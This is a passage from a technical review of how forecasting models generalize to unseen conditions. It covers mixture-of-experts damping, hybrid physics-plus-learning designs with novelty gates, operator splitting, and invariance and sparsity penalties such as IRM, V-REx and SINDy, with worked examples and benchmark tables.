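Take two experts with r = 0.95 and angles a quarter turn apart, so that their operators are 0.95 and 0.95i. Their average is

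λ = 0.475 + 0.475i

and its size is √(0.475² + 0.475²), or 0.67. After ten steps, either expert alone keeps 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent, of the original amplitude. The averaged operator keeps 0.67¹⁰, or about 2 percent. The two experts turn the state in different directions, and part of their effects cancels out.

More generally, if one expert has weight w and the angles differ by Δ, the size of the mixed operator is

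r √(1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − cos Δ))

The damping is strongest when the weights are equal and disappears when one expert has all the weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the same quarter turn, 22 percent of the amplitude remains after ten steps. Training can't fully compensate by making the experts less damped, because Pandey's design keeps r below 0.99, which limits the mixed operator's size to 0.70 at equal weights and a quarter turn.

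This effect may explain why the mixture's predictions of the chaotic regime looked too smooth. The mixture's error there was 61 percent lower than the single expert's, but a plot showed that its predictions had lost most of the attractor's fine structure. However, the derivation can't fully explain the results, because there is little averaging and little damping if the router gives nearly all the weight to one expert.

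Alternatively, each expert can keep its own state and the network can average only their predictions, so that averaging doesn't shrink the states. Pandey found an error of 0.071 with this method and 0.084 with averaged operators. Both errors are far above those in the main experiment, and Pandey reports a single figure for each method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A mixture that forecasts new systems

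DynaMix, the pretrained model from the earlier comparison of long rollouts, is also a mixture of experts. Hemmer and Durstewitz trained it on simulations of 34 chaotic or cyclic systems and tested it on 54 others (*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, 2025). The model received a stretch of data from each new system and forecast what came next without further training.

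On these new systems too, DynaMix reproduced long-run behavior better than time-series foundation models such as Chronos-2. Its ten-step forecasts were about as accurate as those of the best competitors, although it has only about 10,000 parameters. On the chaotic Lorenz-63 system, its forecasts had a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.96, close to the true value of 0.87. The forecast from a version of Chronos had an exponent of 0.02 because it repeated a fixed pattern.

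DynaMix has ten experts. At each step, they all start from the same state, and the next state is a weighted average of their results. For linear experts this would be the same as averaging their operators, so Pandey's results don't rule out this kind of mixing in general. The two models differ in several other ways:

- DynaMix's experts are small recurrent networks with some nonlinear units, and nothing in their design forces each one to be damped.
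- Its router reads a long stretch of past data, typically 500 steps or more, and gives most attention to moments when the system was in a similar state.
- Its training includes short rollouts, with the state reset to the data every ten steps. An oscillation that shrinks to 2 percent in ten steps would greatly increase the training error.
- Its training data contain about 600,000 series from 34 systems, compared with Pandey's three regimes.

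Hemmer and Durstewitz tested some of these differences separately. They found that DynaMix did worse without the special training method, without the attention step, or with training data from Lorenz-type systems only. It also did worse with fewer than five experts. Removing experts also makes the model smaller, so this result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from dividing the work.

The 54 test systems were new, but they don't strictly count as unseen combinations because nobody has broken the 88 systems down into factors. A test system may recombine behaviors from training, or it may closely resemble one training system. The experts do specialize to some extent, with different mixtures active in different types of motion.

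Hemmer and Durstewitz report that DynaMix also has severe difficulties when a system passes a tipping point or its statistical properties change during the forecast, and when its time scales differ widely. DynaMix was not trained on any real data, and its results there were mixed. Its error on brain scans was 0.45, compared with 0.85 for the best competitor in the table, but its error on road traffic was 6.93, compared with 3.16 for the best competitor.

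### Drawing one expert, and sharing one forecast

Averaging can also fail when a system can follow either of two paths. Quiblier and colleagues designed MODE for cells that develop into one of two types. Near the point where the paths split, cells in almost the same state move in different directions. If half move up and half move down, each at speed 1, their average vertical velocity is zero, so a model that averages them predicts that cells continue straight ahead, which no real cell does.

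Each expert in MODE is an explicit equation for the rate of change, and the router gives each expert a probability that can depend on the cell's state. In a rollout, MODE draws one expert at random at each step instead of averaging them. This works if the router gives one expert a high probability once a cell has moved a little way along one branch, so that later draws keep choosing the same expert. Otherwise, many random draws between up and down would largely cancel out, as they would with averaging.

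MODE can also separate mixed populations without labels. When Quiblier and colleagues mixed data from two versions of the Lorenz system, MODE's grouping scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while two standard clustering methods scored 0. The researchers trained on 80% of the data from each system and tested on the rest, so these results, like Pandey's, concern regimes seen in training.

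*DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) uses one shared network to make the main forecast and regimes, such as calm or turbulent periods, to describe the uncertainty around it. For an electricity price, the router might widen the likely range on a stormy day, but the regimes do not contain separate rules for how demand and wind set the price. If the shared network predicts 130 euros on the windy winter evening, a wider range makes the forecast less overconfident but does not correct the rule behind it.

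On ten benchmarks, DeRegiME scored 20.3 percent better than the strongest comparable model on a measure based on the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Its mean squared error was only 4.7 percent lower, which fits a design that mainly models uncertainty.

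## Forecasters whose parts are specified in advance

A designer can also specify in advance how a forecaster divides the work among its parts, and leave training to fill them in. If the designer knows that the price in the invented electricity market is a multiple of net load, only the multiplier has to be learned, and one past price is enough. On the calm winter evening, net load was 65 GW and the price was 130 euros, so the multiplier is 2 euros per gigawatt. The price on the windy winter evening, with a net load of 35 GW, should therefore be 70 euros. An additive forecaster needs all five seen prices to reach the same answer.

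Three recent designs split the work between designer and training in different ways:

| | What the designer fixes | What the data supply |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiation experts** | The split into clear and cloudy sky, and the inputs of each expert | Four networks, one for each kind of sky and each output |
| **Rule plus correction** | The factors, the form of the rule that combines them, and a test for unfamiliar inputs | The details of the rule, and a correction to it |
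| **Operator splitting** | The assumption that physical effects add up | A network for each training system, and the choice of which ones to combine |

### Clear sky and cloudy sky

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, used data from a climate simulation to predict how much sunlight the ground absorbs and how much heat radiation it receives from the air above. Clouds affect both, so each quantity has one expert for clear sky and one for cloudy sky:

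ŷ = (1 − w) f_clear(x) + w f_cloudy(x)

The weight w runs from 0 for a clear sky to 1 for a cloudy one. The routers in the previous section had to learn such weights together with the experts, and often failed. Here a short formula computes w, which increases with humidity and with cloud water near the ground, and as the sun gets lower. The researchers calibrated this formula as part of a simpler physical model and froze it before they trained the experts. At night, a fixed rule sets the absorbed sunlight to zero.

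Each expert receives only the inputs that matter for its task. The clear-sky expert for heat radiation has four inputs: humidity, air temperature, air pressure and the heat rising from the ground. It doesn't receive the height of the sun, so it can't use that as a stand-in for temperature, a shortcut that might work in summer and fail in winter. The cloudy-sky expert also receives cloud water. The two sunlight experts have nine and ten inputs, including the height of the sun and the reflectivity of the ground.

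The physical model uses the same split but replaces the experts with formulas, with 38 adjustable numbers in all. It calculates absorbed sunlight by multiplying the incoming amount by the share that gets through the air, the share that the ground doesn't reflect and a factor for the height of the sun. If ice raises the reflected share from 0.2 to 0.6, the formula halves the absorbed sunlight in any season.

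Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared these two models with a plain network and with Squeezeformer, an architecture that had won a competition on the same simulation data. They trained each model on one season in the northern mid-latitudes and tested it on all four. They measured robustness by dividing a model's error in a new season by the error of the same kind of model trained on that season.

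The physical model was the least accurate in the season it was trained on but lost the least accuracy in other seasons. The two standard networks were the most accurate in their training season and lost the most accuracy in other seasons. The four experts ranked between them on both measures. The order was the same for every training season, although the researchers had tuned the models' settings only on summer data.

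A robust model in this sense can still be the worse forecaster. If a plain network's error rises from 4 to 6 in a new season and the physical model's rises from 10 to 11, the physical model is more robust, but the network is still far more accurate. In the experiment, the plain network degraded more steeply than the experts and the physical model but remained more accurate than both in every season. In the conference poster *Beyond In-Distribution Skill*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner state that the 38-parameter model "outperforms large neural networks out-of-distribution", which fits the relative measure but not the accuracy reported in the paper. The experts would be the better choice only under a shift large enough to make them more accurate than the network.

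It is also hard to tell which part of the design made the experts more robust. They differ from the plain network in the split by cloudiness, the choice of inputs, the fixed value at night, the separate network for each output and their smaller size (2.1 million parameters instead of 8.4 million). Testing a plain network that received w as an extra input, or four experts that all received every input, would separate some of these effects.

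### A fixed rule and a correction that switches off

Xue adds a learned correction r to a rule whose form is fixed:

ŷ = C(m₁, …, m_K) + γ · r(x)

Networks estimate the factors m₁ to m_K, and C combines them. For German electricity prices, C starts from a slow-moving base level and raises its forecast when net load is higher than it was 24 hours earlier. The correction can use other patterns that helped in the past, such as regularities in recent prices. The correction's weight γ is near 1 for familiar inputs and shrinks toward 0 as they become unfamiliar.

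To judge familiarity, Xue uses the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a point lies from the center of the training data, taking into account how the factors usually vary together. For two factors that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is

d² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

In the invented price history, ρ is −0.79, and d² is at most 2.7 in the five seen cells. On the windy winter evening, demand and renewables are each 1.6 standard deviations above average, and d² is 24. Checking the range of each factor separately would not flag this evening, because both values occurred in training.

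Xue's test for the German market covers demand, renewable output, net load and the 24-hour change in net load. (Net load is just the difference between the first two, so it adds no information of its own.) The cutoff is the distance that 95 percent of the training inputs stay within. The table compares the forecaster with and without this test:

| | Historical error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|
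| **Synthetic data:** PatchTST | 0.044 | 0.283 |
| **Synthetic data:** rule and correction, no test | 0.018 | 0.330 |
| **Synthetic data:** rule and correction, with test | 0.022 | 0.095 |
| **German prices:** PatchTST | 0.298 | 0.417 |
| **German prices:** rule and correction, no test | 0.142 | 0.424 |
| **German prices:** rule and correction, with test | 0.141 | 0.178 |

Without the test, the forecaster's historical error was less than half of PatchTST's on both datasets, but its error after the shift was no lower than PatchTST's. The error after the shift also varied a lot between random seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 on the synthetic data and 0.14 on the German data. With the test, the standard deviations fell to 0.03 and 0.006. The right factors and rule were therefore not enough while a flexible correction stayed active.

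After the shift, the test rejected every window of the synthetic data and 98.4 percent of the German ones. The low errors on the shifted data therefore come almost entirely from the fixed rule, and a forecaster with no correction should have done about as well there. The test makes it possible to use the correction in normal times.

Xue doesn't report the rule's error on its own for historical data, but the synthetic results allow a rough estimate. The test rejected 3.8 percent of the historical windows, and the average error rose from 0.0181 to 0.0215. If the two versions are otherwise the same, losing the correction added about 0.09 to the error in the rejected windows. The rule alone would then have an error of roughly 0.1 both before and after the shift, as expected of a correct rule, and the correction would remove most of that error in normal times.

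The test checks only the inputs, so it can't show whether the rule still holds. When the emissions charge raises the cost of each gigawatt, demand and wind look the same as before, so the test rejects nothing. Xue asks designers to list known changes of this kind beforehand, such as the negative prices that occur when renewable supply is very high, but designers can't list a change that nobody expects.

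An earlier climate model shows how much depends on the choice of test. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, added a learned correction to a coarse physical simulation and switched it off wherever a column of air looked unfamiliar. They tried a range check on each temperature value and a one-class support vector machine, which scores a column by its similarity to selected training columns. Each run was meant to last a year:

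| | Share of columns without correction | Temperature error (K) | Rainfall error (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical simulation alone** | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 |
| **Correction always on** | 0% | 2.43 (crashed after 38 days) | 3.39 |
| **Range check on temperature** | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 |
| **Similarity check on temperature** | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| **Similarity check on temperature and humidity** | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 |

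The range check and the first similarity check switched off the correction about equally often, but the range check made the simulation much worse than it was with no correction, while the similarity check made it better. A range check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, which may be why it failed here.

An alternative to switching off the learned part is to fine-tune the hybrid model on extra examples generated by its physical part. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) did this for a model of a chemical reaction in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*. The model had failed under shifted conditions even though its physical equations were still valid, and after fine-tuning it generalized to the new conditions. This method also depends on the physics being right, since wrong equations would produce wrong examples.

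### Searching for a combination at forecast time

Neural operator splitting leaves more of the decision to the data. Serrano and colleagues collect the small networks that DISCO produces, called operators, in a dictionary of 17 to 256, depending on the task. Given 16 frames of a new system, the procedure searches the dictionary in four steps:

1. It scores each operator by how well it predicts every frame from the one before.
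2. It keeps the best four (eight in one of the tasks).
3. It tries adding every other operator to each of the four, and again keeps the best four combinations.
4. It repeats the third step until the error improves by less than 5 percent or a combination has five operators.

This is called beam search. With 256 operators, it scores about 1,300 candidates in the first two rounds, while scoring every pair would take 32,640 trials.

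The chosen operators then act in turn within each time step, and their order affects the accuracy. Suppose a quantity starts at 0, grows at a constant rate of 1 and also decays at a rate equal to its size. After 0.1 time units, the true value is 0.0952. Applying the decay first and then the growth gives 0.1. Applying half the decay, all the growth and then the other half of the decay gives 0.0951. Serrano and colleagues say this symmetric order is also more accurate for operators.

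Splitting had the lowest error on six of the seven unseen combinations in their tests. An earlier table covered three of them, including the exception, nonlinear advection with diffusion. These are the other four (dispersion makes short and long waves travel at different speeds):

| | Best of MPP, FNO, Zebra and GEPS | DISCO | DISCO with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonlinear advection + dispersion** | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.049 |
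| **Diffusion + dispersion** | 0.038 | 0.120 | 0.007 |
| **All three effects** | 0.128 | 0.164 | 0.036 |
| **Reaction + diffusion** | 0.127 | 0.245 | 0.089 |

Splitting can also handle parameter values outside the training range by combining operators for values inside it. Training covered advection speeds up to 1, but the procedure can represent a speed of 2.5 by combining operators for speeds of 1, 1 and 0.5. At speeds between 1 and 3, its error was 0.052, compared with 0.768 for plain DISCO.

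Each new system requires a separate search. On one Nvidia A100 processor, a search took about 21 seconds for advection with diffusion. GEPS, which adapts by further training on the observed frames, needed about 57 seconds to reach an error of 0.034, more than twice that of splitting. Much of the search may be unnecessary. Reducing the dictionary to 64 operators raised the error from 0.015 to 0.017, and in a separate test, fitting two frames worked as well as fitting 16. Computation grows in proportion to the number of operators and the number of frames, so making both reductions could cut it by a factor of about 32, although Serrano and colleagues didn't test them together. Searches would take longer for three-dimensional systems because each operator takes longer to run.

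A designer who knows the equation does not need to search for it. *Generalizing PDE Emulation with Equation-Aware Neural Operators* (2025) reports that networks told the coefficients of each equation made stable forecasts of the Burgers equation, which was absent from their training data. Both of the Burgers equation's terms did appear together in training, in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, but there the diffusion term has the opposite sign and adds energy instead of removing it. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators*, specify even more in advance. They split the equations of fluid flow by hand, use standard numerical formulas for the linear terms and train a separate network for each nonlinear one. They report that this design improves results on unseen physics.

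### When the structure is wrong

Each operator in Serrano and colleagues' dictionary comes from a training system with known coefficients, so the chosen combination also gives an estimate of the new system's coefficients. They also tested their method on systems with an effect missing from the dictionary, adding nonlinear advection of strength ε to a system with an advection speed of 0.5 and a diffusion coefficient of 0.3.

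| ε | Error of plain DISCO | Error with splitting | Estimated speed | Estimated diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.319 | 0.055 | 0.495 | 0.316 |
| **0.05** | 0.355 | 0.061 | 0.518 | 0.315 |
| **0.25** | 0.704 | 0.184 | 0.502 | 0.276 |
| **0.5** | 0.843 | 0.414 | 0.496 | 0.125 |
| **1** | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.496 | 0.048 |

A small missing effect did little harm. At ε = 0.5, splitting still had half the error of plain DISCO. But its estimate of diffusion was less than half the true value, because the search had used the diffusion operators to approximate the missing effect. A user who compared only the two errors would not notice that the decomposition was wrong.

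Models of river flow show the same problem more starkly. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, used models that route rainwater through a set of stores called buckets before it reaches the river. An LSTM adjusted the buckets' settings for each day. The researchers then replaced the sensible structure with either a single bucket or a deliberately implausible arrangement in which rain passes through the deep groundwater before reaching the soil. The scores below are medians over 669 British river basins, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting a river's average flow.

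| | Constant settings | Settings from the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensible structure** | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| **Single bucket** | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| **Implausible structure** | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| **LSTM alone** | | 0.87 |

When the LSTM controlled the settings, even the implausible structure beat the sensible one with constant settings. Comparing soil moisture with an independent estimate didn't expose the wrong structures either. The correlation was 0.86 for the sensible model and 0.85 for the implausible one. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen because the LSTM can hold some settings at values where they have no effect, or vary them so that they cancel out what a bucket does.

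These scores come from later years in the same basins, so they don't show how a wrong structure would perform under a large shift. In a follow-up, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) tested hybrids on extreme floods, though only with sensible structures. The hybrids mostly matched the LSTM and had slightly lower errors in the most extreme cases. The benefit of a good structure may therefore be small until conditions become very unusual.

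Even when a forecaster's physical equations are correct, different learned parts can fit past data equally well. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) compares models that combine physical equations with neural networks on a pendulum. The models reproduced the observed data about equally well but performed differently outside the training range. The best one had learned from several related tasks, and the paper's theory requires at least seven distinct tasks to determine the learned part for this pendulum.

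### How much of the answer the designer supplied

One could object that all three designs generalize because a person has given them the answer, and this is largely true in the synthetic tests. Xue wrote both the generator and the forecaster's rule, and Serrano and colleagues chose equations with additive effects. These tests show that a forecaster can use a correct structure and learn the rest, but they don't show how often designers will know the correct structure.

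The German market is a better test because nobody designed it to fit the rule. The role of net load was also well known before the shift began in 2015, so a designer could have written the rule beforehand. But Xue wrote it years later, when it was already clear that the link between net load and price had held.

Comparing the German forecasters shows roughly how much the fixed rule contributed. PatchTST also received demand and renewable output, so access to the right variables can't explain its higher error. The simple rule selected by Xue's earlier backtest search had a shifted error of 0.210, which closes 87 percent of the gap between PatchTST and the fixed rule with the test. On these data, someone who knew which variables and simple forms to try could therefore have achieved most of the gain by using the backtest to choose among them. On the synthetic data, the selected rule had an error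 of 0.611, and all of the gain came from specifying the rule in advance.

Serrano and colleagues tested operator splitting with and without some of the help it is given. In several tasks, DISCO's training used labels identifying which trajectories followed the same equation. When they removed the part of the training method that relies on these labels, the error on frictionless flow with diffusion rose from 0.066 to 0.563, about the same as plain DISCO's 0.572. The search helped little on that task unless training had produced operators that worked from new starting states.

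Separating advection from diffusion in training mattered less. When every training trajectory combined the two, the search still reduced the error from 0.278 to 0.190 on a test that extended both coefficients beyond their usual range. With 64 operators instead of 256, the reduction was smaller, from 0.313 to 0.267.

None of the three designs has been tested with the kind of control used in the river study, which gave a wrong structure the same learned parts as the right one. For the German market, such a test could replace net load with the sum of demand and renewable output, refit everything else and score both versions after the shift. If the wrong version did nearly as well, the gain would have come from using a simple rule and switching off the correction, not from representing the market correctly.

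## Penalties that favor stable or sparse structure

Designers who can't specify a forecaster's structure in advance can still steer training toward a certain kind of structure by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = training error + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. When several rules fit the training data equally well, the penalty alone decides between them. In the invented price history, demand (D) and renewable supply (R) add up to either 60 or 75 GW in all five seen cells. The product (D + R − 60)(D + R − 75) is therefore zero in each of them, and both of these rules fit all five prices exactly:

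price = 2D − 2R

price = 2D − 2R + (D + R − 60)(D + R − 75)/45

The first rule predicts 70 euros for the windy winter evening, and the second predicts 100. The second rule has six terms when multiplied out (a constant, D, R, D², R² and DR), while the first has two. A penalty on the number of terms therefore selects the first rule, however small λ is.

The penalties in this section apply to the learned rule itself, unlike router-balancing penalties, which only control how often each expert is used. Invariance penalties favor rules that work the same way in every training regime, which should remove shortcuts. Sparsity penalties favor rules with few terms, and independence penalties favor rules with separate parts.

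### A stable predictor and an unstable one

The earlier example of a broker's quote shows how an invariance penalty works. The price is a known part plus an unpredictable part with variance 1, and the quote is the final price plus an error. Suppose the variance of that error was 1 in the first year of training data and 3 in the second. The known factors predict the price equally well in both years, but the quote is less correlated with the price in the second.

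Take a forecast that starts from the known part and moves a share b of the way toward the quote. If the quote's error has variance s, the forecast's mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + s b²

The best share is 1/(1 + s), which is one half in the first year and one quarter in the second. Plain training, which minimizes the average error over all the data, gives a share of one third, with an error of 0.56 in the first year and 0.78 in the second. A forecast that ignores the quote has an error of 1 every year, however inaccurate the broker's quotes become.

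Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for features of the input for which one and the same final predictor is the best in every regime. Their method, IRM, is

minimize Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimize R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every regime e

Here Φ turns the input into features, w turns the features into a forecast, and R_e is the average error in regime e. If Φ keeps only the known part of the price, the best w is the same in both years. If Φ also keeps the quote, the best w differs between the years, which violates the condition.

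This condition is hard to enforce during training, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Φ is now the whole forecast and w is a single number that multiplies it. If the slope is zero, scaling the forecast slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that regime. With all values measured from their averages, the slope for the plain rule (b = 1/3) is −0.22 in the first year and +0.22 in the second. The rule is not the best one in either year, because scaling the forecast up would reduce its error in the first and scaling it down would reduce its error in the second. Only two linear forecasts, the known part alone and a constant forecast of the average, have a slope of zero in both years. The known part has the lower error, so a strong enough penalty leads to the stable rule.

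### Making the errors equal

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalize differences between the errors themselves. Their method, V-REx, minimizes

Σ R_e + β Var(R₁, …, R_m)

Setting β = 0 gives plain training. In the broker example, the errors in the two years differ by 2b², so their variance is b⁴. The table shows the effect of raising β, including in two possible future years.

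| | Weight on the quote | Error in year 1 | Error in year 2 | Future year, s = 9 | Future year, s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **β = 0** | 0.333 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.44 | 11.56 |
| **β = 100** | 0.170 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 3.58 |
| **β = 10,000** | 0.044 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| **Quote ignored** | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty makes the forecaster worse in the training years, so a backtest on those years would select β = 0. The best penalty strength also depends on how careless the broker becomes. If the broker becomes only moderately careless (s = 9), a small weight on the quote is better than none.

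Even a β of 10,000 doesn't remove the quote completely, because b⁴ is tiny when b is small. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses the square root of the variance instead and proposes a way to tune the penalty's strength. In the example, this penalty is b², and a strength of 100 cuts the weight on the quote to 0.019.

Equal errors are the wrong goal when some regimes are noisier than others. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where the unpredictable part of the outcome has variance 10 in one regime and 20 in the other. The unstable input equals the outcome plus an error with variance 1 in both. The stable rule has errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalizes it for the difference. Copying the unstable input gives an error of 1 in both regimes and no penalty, so V-REx selects this shortcut. The IRM penalty still rules it out. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this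 weakness of V-REx, which did poorly in their tests with unequal noise. The weakness matters for forecasting because many series, including electricity prices, are more volatile in some years than in others.

IRM has a different weakness under covariate shift, where only the distribution of the inputs changes. The full set of inputs then already supports an invariant rule, so IRM should do no better than plain training, as Krueger and colleagues point out. The windy winter evening is this kind of shift for a forecaster that receives demand and renewable supply. Although IRM can remove a misleading quote, it was not designed to fill in combinations of inputs missing from the training data.

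### How many regimes it takes

Two regimes were enough to expose one unstable input. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show how the number of regimes needed grows with the number of unstable inputs. In their model, a label's relation to some hidden features is fixed, while its relation to others varies by regime. They assume unlimited data, so any failure comes from the method rather than a small sample.

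For linear models, invariant risk minimization (IRM) recovers the best stable predictor if there are more training regimes than unstable features. Otherwise, its solution relies on unstable features. With ten unstable features, for example, IRM needs at least eleven regimes. With too few regimes, a predictor that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the best stable one.

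The result for nonlinear models is more negative. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost minimizes the IRM loss and behaves almost exactly like the right predictor on the training regimes. Far enough from those regimes, it makes nearly the same predictions as a predictor from plain training, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable correlations reverse. They extend these results to V-REx and similar penalties. As with Dong and Ma's construction, training may never find such a predictor.

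The positive results also require many regimes. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal errors identify the true causes in a linear system if the regimes include three different interventions on every input. A forecaster that uses 168 hours of past prices would need 504 regimes, each created by fixing one past price at a chosen value. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem for linear models pessimistic because two or three regimes were enough in their experiments.

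### Plain training is hard to beat

The best-known of those experiments is Colored MNIST, in which a network sorts images of handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75 percent of the time. They also colored each digit red or green, so that color predicts the label 80 percent of the time in one training regime and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test.

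| Accuracy (%) | Training regimes | Test regime |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain training** | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| **IRM** | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| **V-REx** | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| **Plain training without color** | 73.5 | 73.0 |

With either penalty, a network performed nearly as well as the network that never saw color. But the researchers used the test regime to choose the settings, including the penalty's strength, and performance is sensitive to them. Krueger and colleagues also tried versions of the task in which some classes, digits or shades were much more common in one training regime than in the other. In the more unbalanced versions, none of 340 random IRM settings did better than chance, and only 2 to 24 percent of V-REx settings did.

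Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. They built DomainBed, a benchmark comparing nine methods on seven image datasets with three such procedures, and found that carefully implemented plain training performed as well as any other method. When Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on four of the datasets and chose its settings using the training regimes, its advantage disappeared. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 52.1 percent, plain training 52.0 and IRM 51.8.

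IRM has not caught up since. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists average accuracies over five DomainBed datasets of 63.3 percent for plain training and 61.6 for IRM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives these averages over four:

| | Network | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **IRM** | ResNet-50 | 52.2 |
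| **CORAL** | ResNet-50 | 58.1 |
| **Plain training** | ResNet-50 | 59.8 |
| **Fishr** | ResNet-50 | 60.8 |
| **SAGM** | ResNet-50 | 61.9 |
| **Plain training** | DeiT-S/16 | 61.9 |

CORAL makes the features of different regimes statistically similar, and Fishr matches the variance of their training gradients. SAGM looks for solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Using a different network with plain training helped as much as the best of these methods.

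Some newer methods, rather than the original invariance penalties, have overtaken plain training on these benchmarks. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that averaging the predictions or the weights of several trained networks beats plain training, but this requires training all of them. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets with a new causal method. In a further test that trained the whole network, however, the method scored 95.0 percent, compared with 95.1 for plain training and 95.2 for IRM. The test regime consisted of photographs, which resemble the network's pretraining images, so there was little left to improve.

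### Few terms

Sparse equation discovery applies a penalty to the number of terms in a rule. Its best-known method is SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016. The researcher writes down a library of candidate terms g₁(x), g₂(x) and so on, and models the system's rate of change as a weighted sum:

dx/dt = ξ₁g₁(x) + ξ₂g₂(x) + … + ξ_n g_n(x)

The ideal weights minimize

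mean squared error + λ × (number of nonzero weights)

Twenty candidate terms have about a million subsets, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. SINDy instead fits all the weights by least squares, sets the small ones to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until nothing changes.

Penalizing extra terms helps with the earlier system dx/dt = x − x³. The rule with an x⁴ term that missed the attractor at −1 needs more than the true rule's two terms, so the penalty counts against it. The true rule remains and correctly predicts the unseen attractor.

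The result depends on the library. Suppose it contains only a constant, x and x². The best fit to the true rates between 0.5 and 2 is

dx/dt = −1.53 + 5.35x − 3.75x²

The fitted rate is negative everywhere below 0.40, so a rollout from any starting point below that diverges to minus infinity. This happens even though the typical error is only 0.06, compared with true rates that run from 0.38 down to −6, and the fitted attractor at 1.03 is close to the true one at 1. No value of λ can fix this, because the penalty can only remove terms from the library. The magnetic pendulum was a more extreme case, where a formula that was off by 1 percent ruined the predictions.

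The library also determines which rules count as simple. In the market where each gigawatt of net load (N) adds 2 euros to the price up to 50 GW and 4 euros beyond that, the price is 2N + 2 max(0, N − 50). This rule has two terms if the library contains max(0, N − 50), but no finite combination of powers of N reproduces it exactly.

Noise is another difficulty, because the rates usually have to be estimated from differences between successive measurements. If measurements 0.01 time units apart each have an error of about 0.01, the estimated rate has an error of about 1.4, larger than many of the true rates in the example. Averaging over more data or smoothing the series reduces this error, but weak true terms can still disappear along with the false ones.

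### Separate parts

Independence penalties encourage a forecaster to store different factors in different places. Deng, Xiao and de Rijke (2026), in *Adaptive Latent Decomposition for Domain Generalization in Time Series Forecasting*, split each input window into a smooth trend and a faster seasonal remainder. One network encodes the trend as a list of hidden numbers, z_t, and another encodes the remainder as z_s. The training loss for these networks includes

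β [ KL(q(z_t) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(q(z_s) ‖ N(0, I)) ]

Here q is the distribution of the hidden numbers for a given input, and N(0, I) is the distribution of independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A larger β reduces how much information the hidden numbers can hold, which is meant to make each one represent a distinct factor.

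The trend and seasonal parts were only partially separated. On web traffic data, 9 percent of the energy in the reconstructed seasonal part was at low frequencies, where it did not belong, but 53 percent of the energy in the trend part was at high frequencies. Deng, Xiao and de Rijke attribute the second figure to their decision to keep slower cycles in the trend.

It may also be wrong to assume that the parts are independent. In the invented price history, demand and renewable supply have a correlation of −0.79, so a penalty on correlated parts discourages storing them separately. The penalty would instead favor their sum and difference, which are uncorrelated in that history because the two factors have the same variance. The difference happens to be net load, which is what a price forecaster needs. If the price depended on demand and renewables in some other way, the same two parts could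 be much less useful.

### Invariance penalties on time series

*WOODS*, the set of ten time-series benchmarks introduced earlier, includes three synthetic datasets modeled on Colored MNIST. In one, each signal is the sum of a slow and a fast wave. The fast wave predicts the label 75 percent of the time in every regime, while the slow wave predicts it 80 or 90 percent of the time in training but 10 percent in testing. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tried 20 random settings of each method and chose among them in two ways. The table shows average accuracies on the three synthetic datasets and on five real datasets on sleep stages, imagined movements, sign language and physical activity.

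| Average accuracy (%) | Plain training | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic, settings chosen on training regimes** | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| **Synthetic, settings chosen on the test regime** | 23.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
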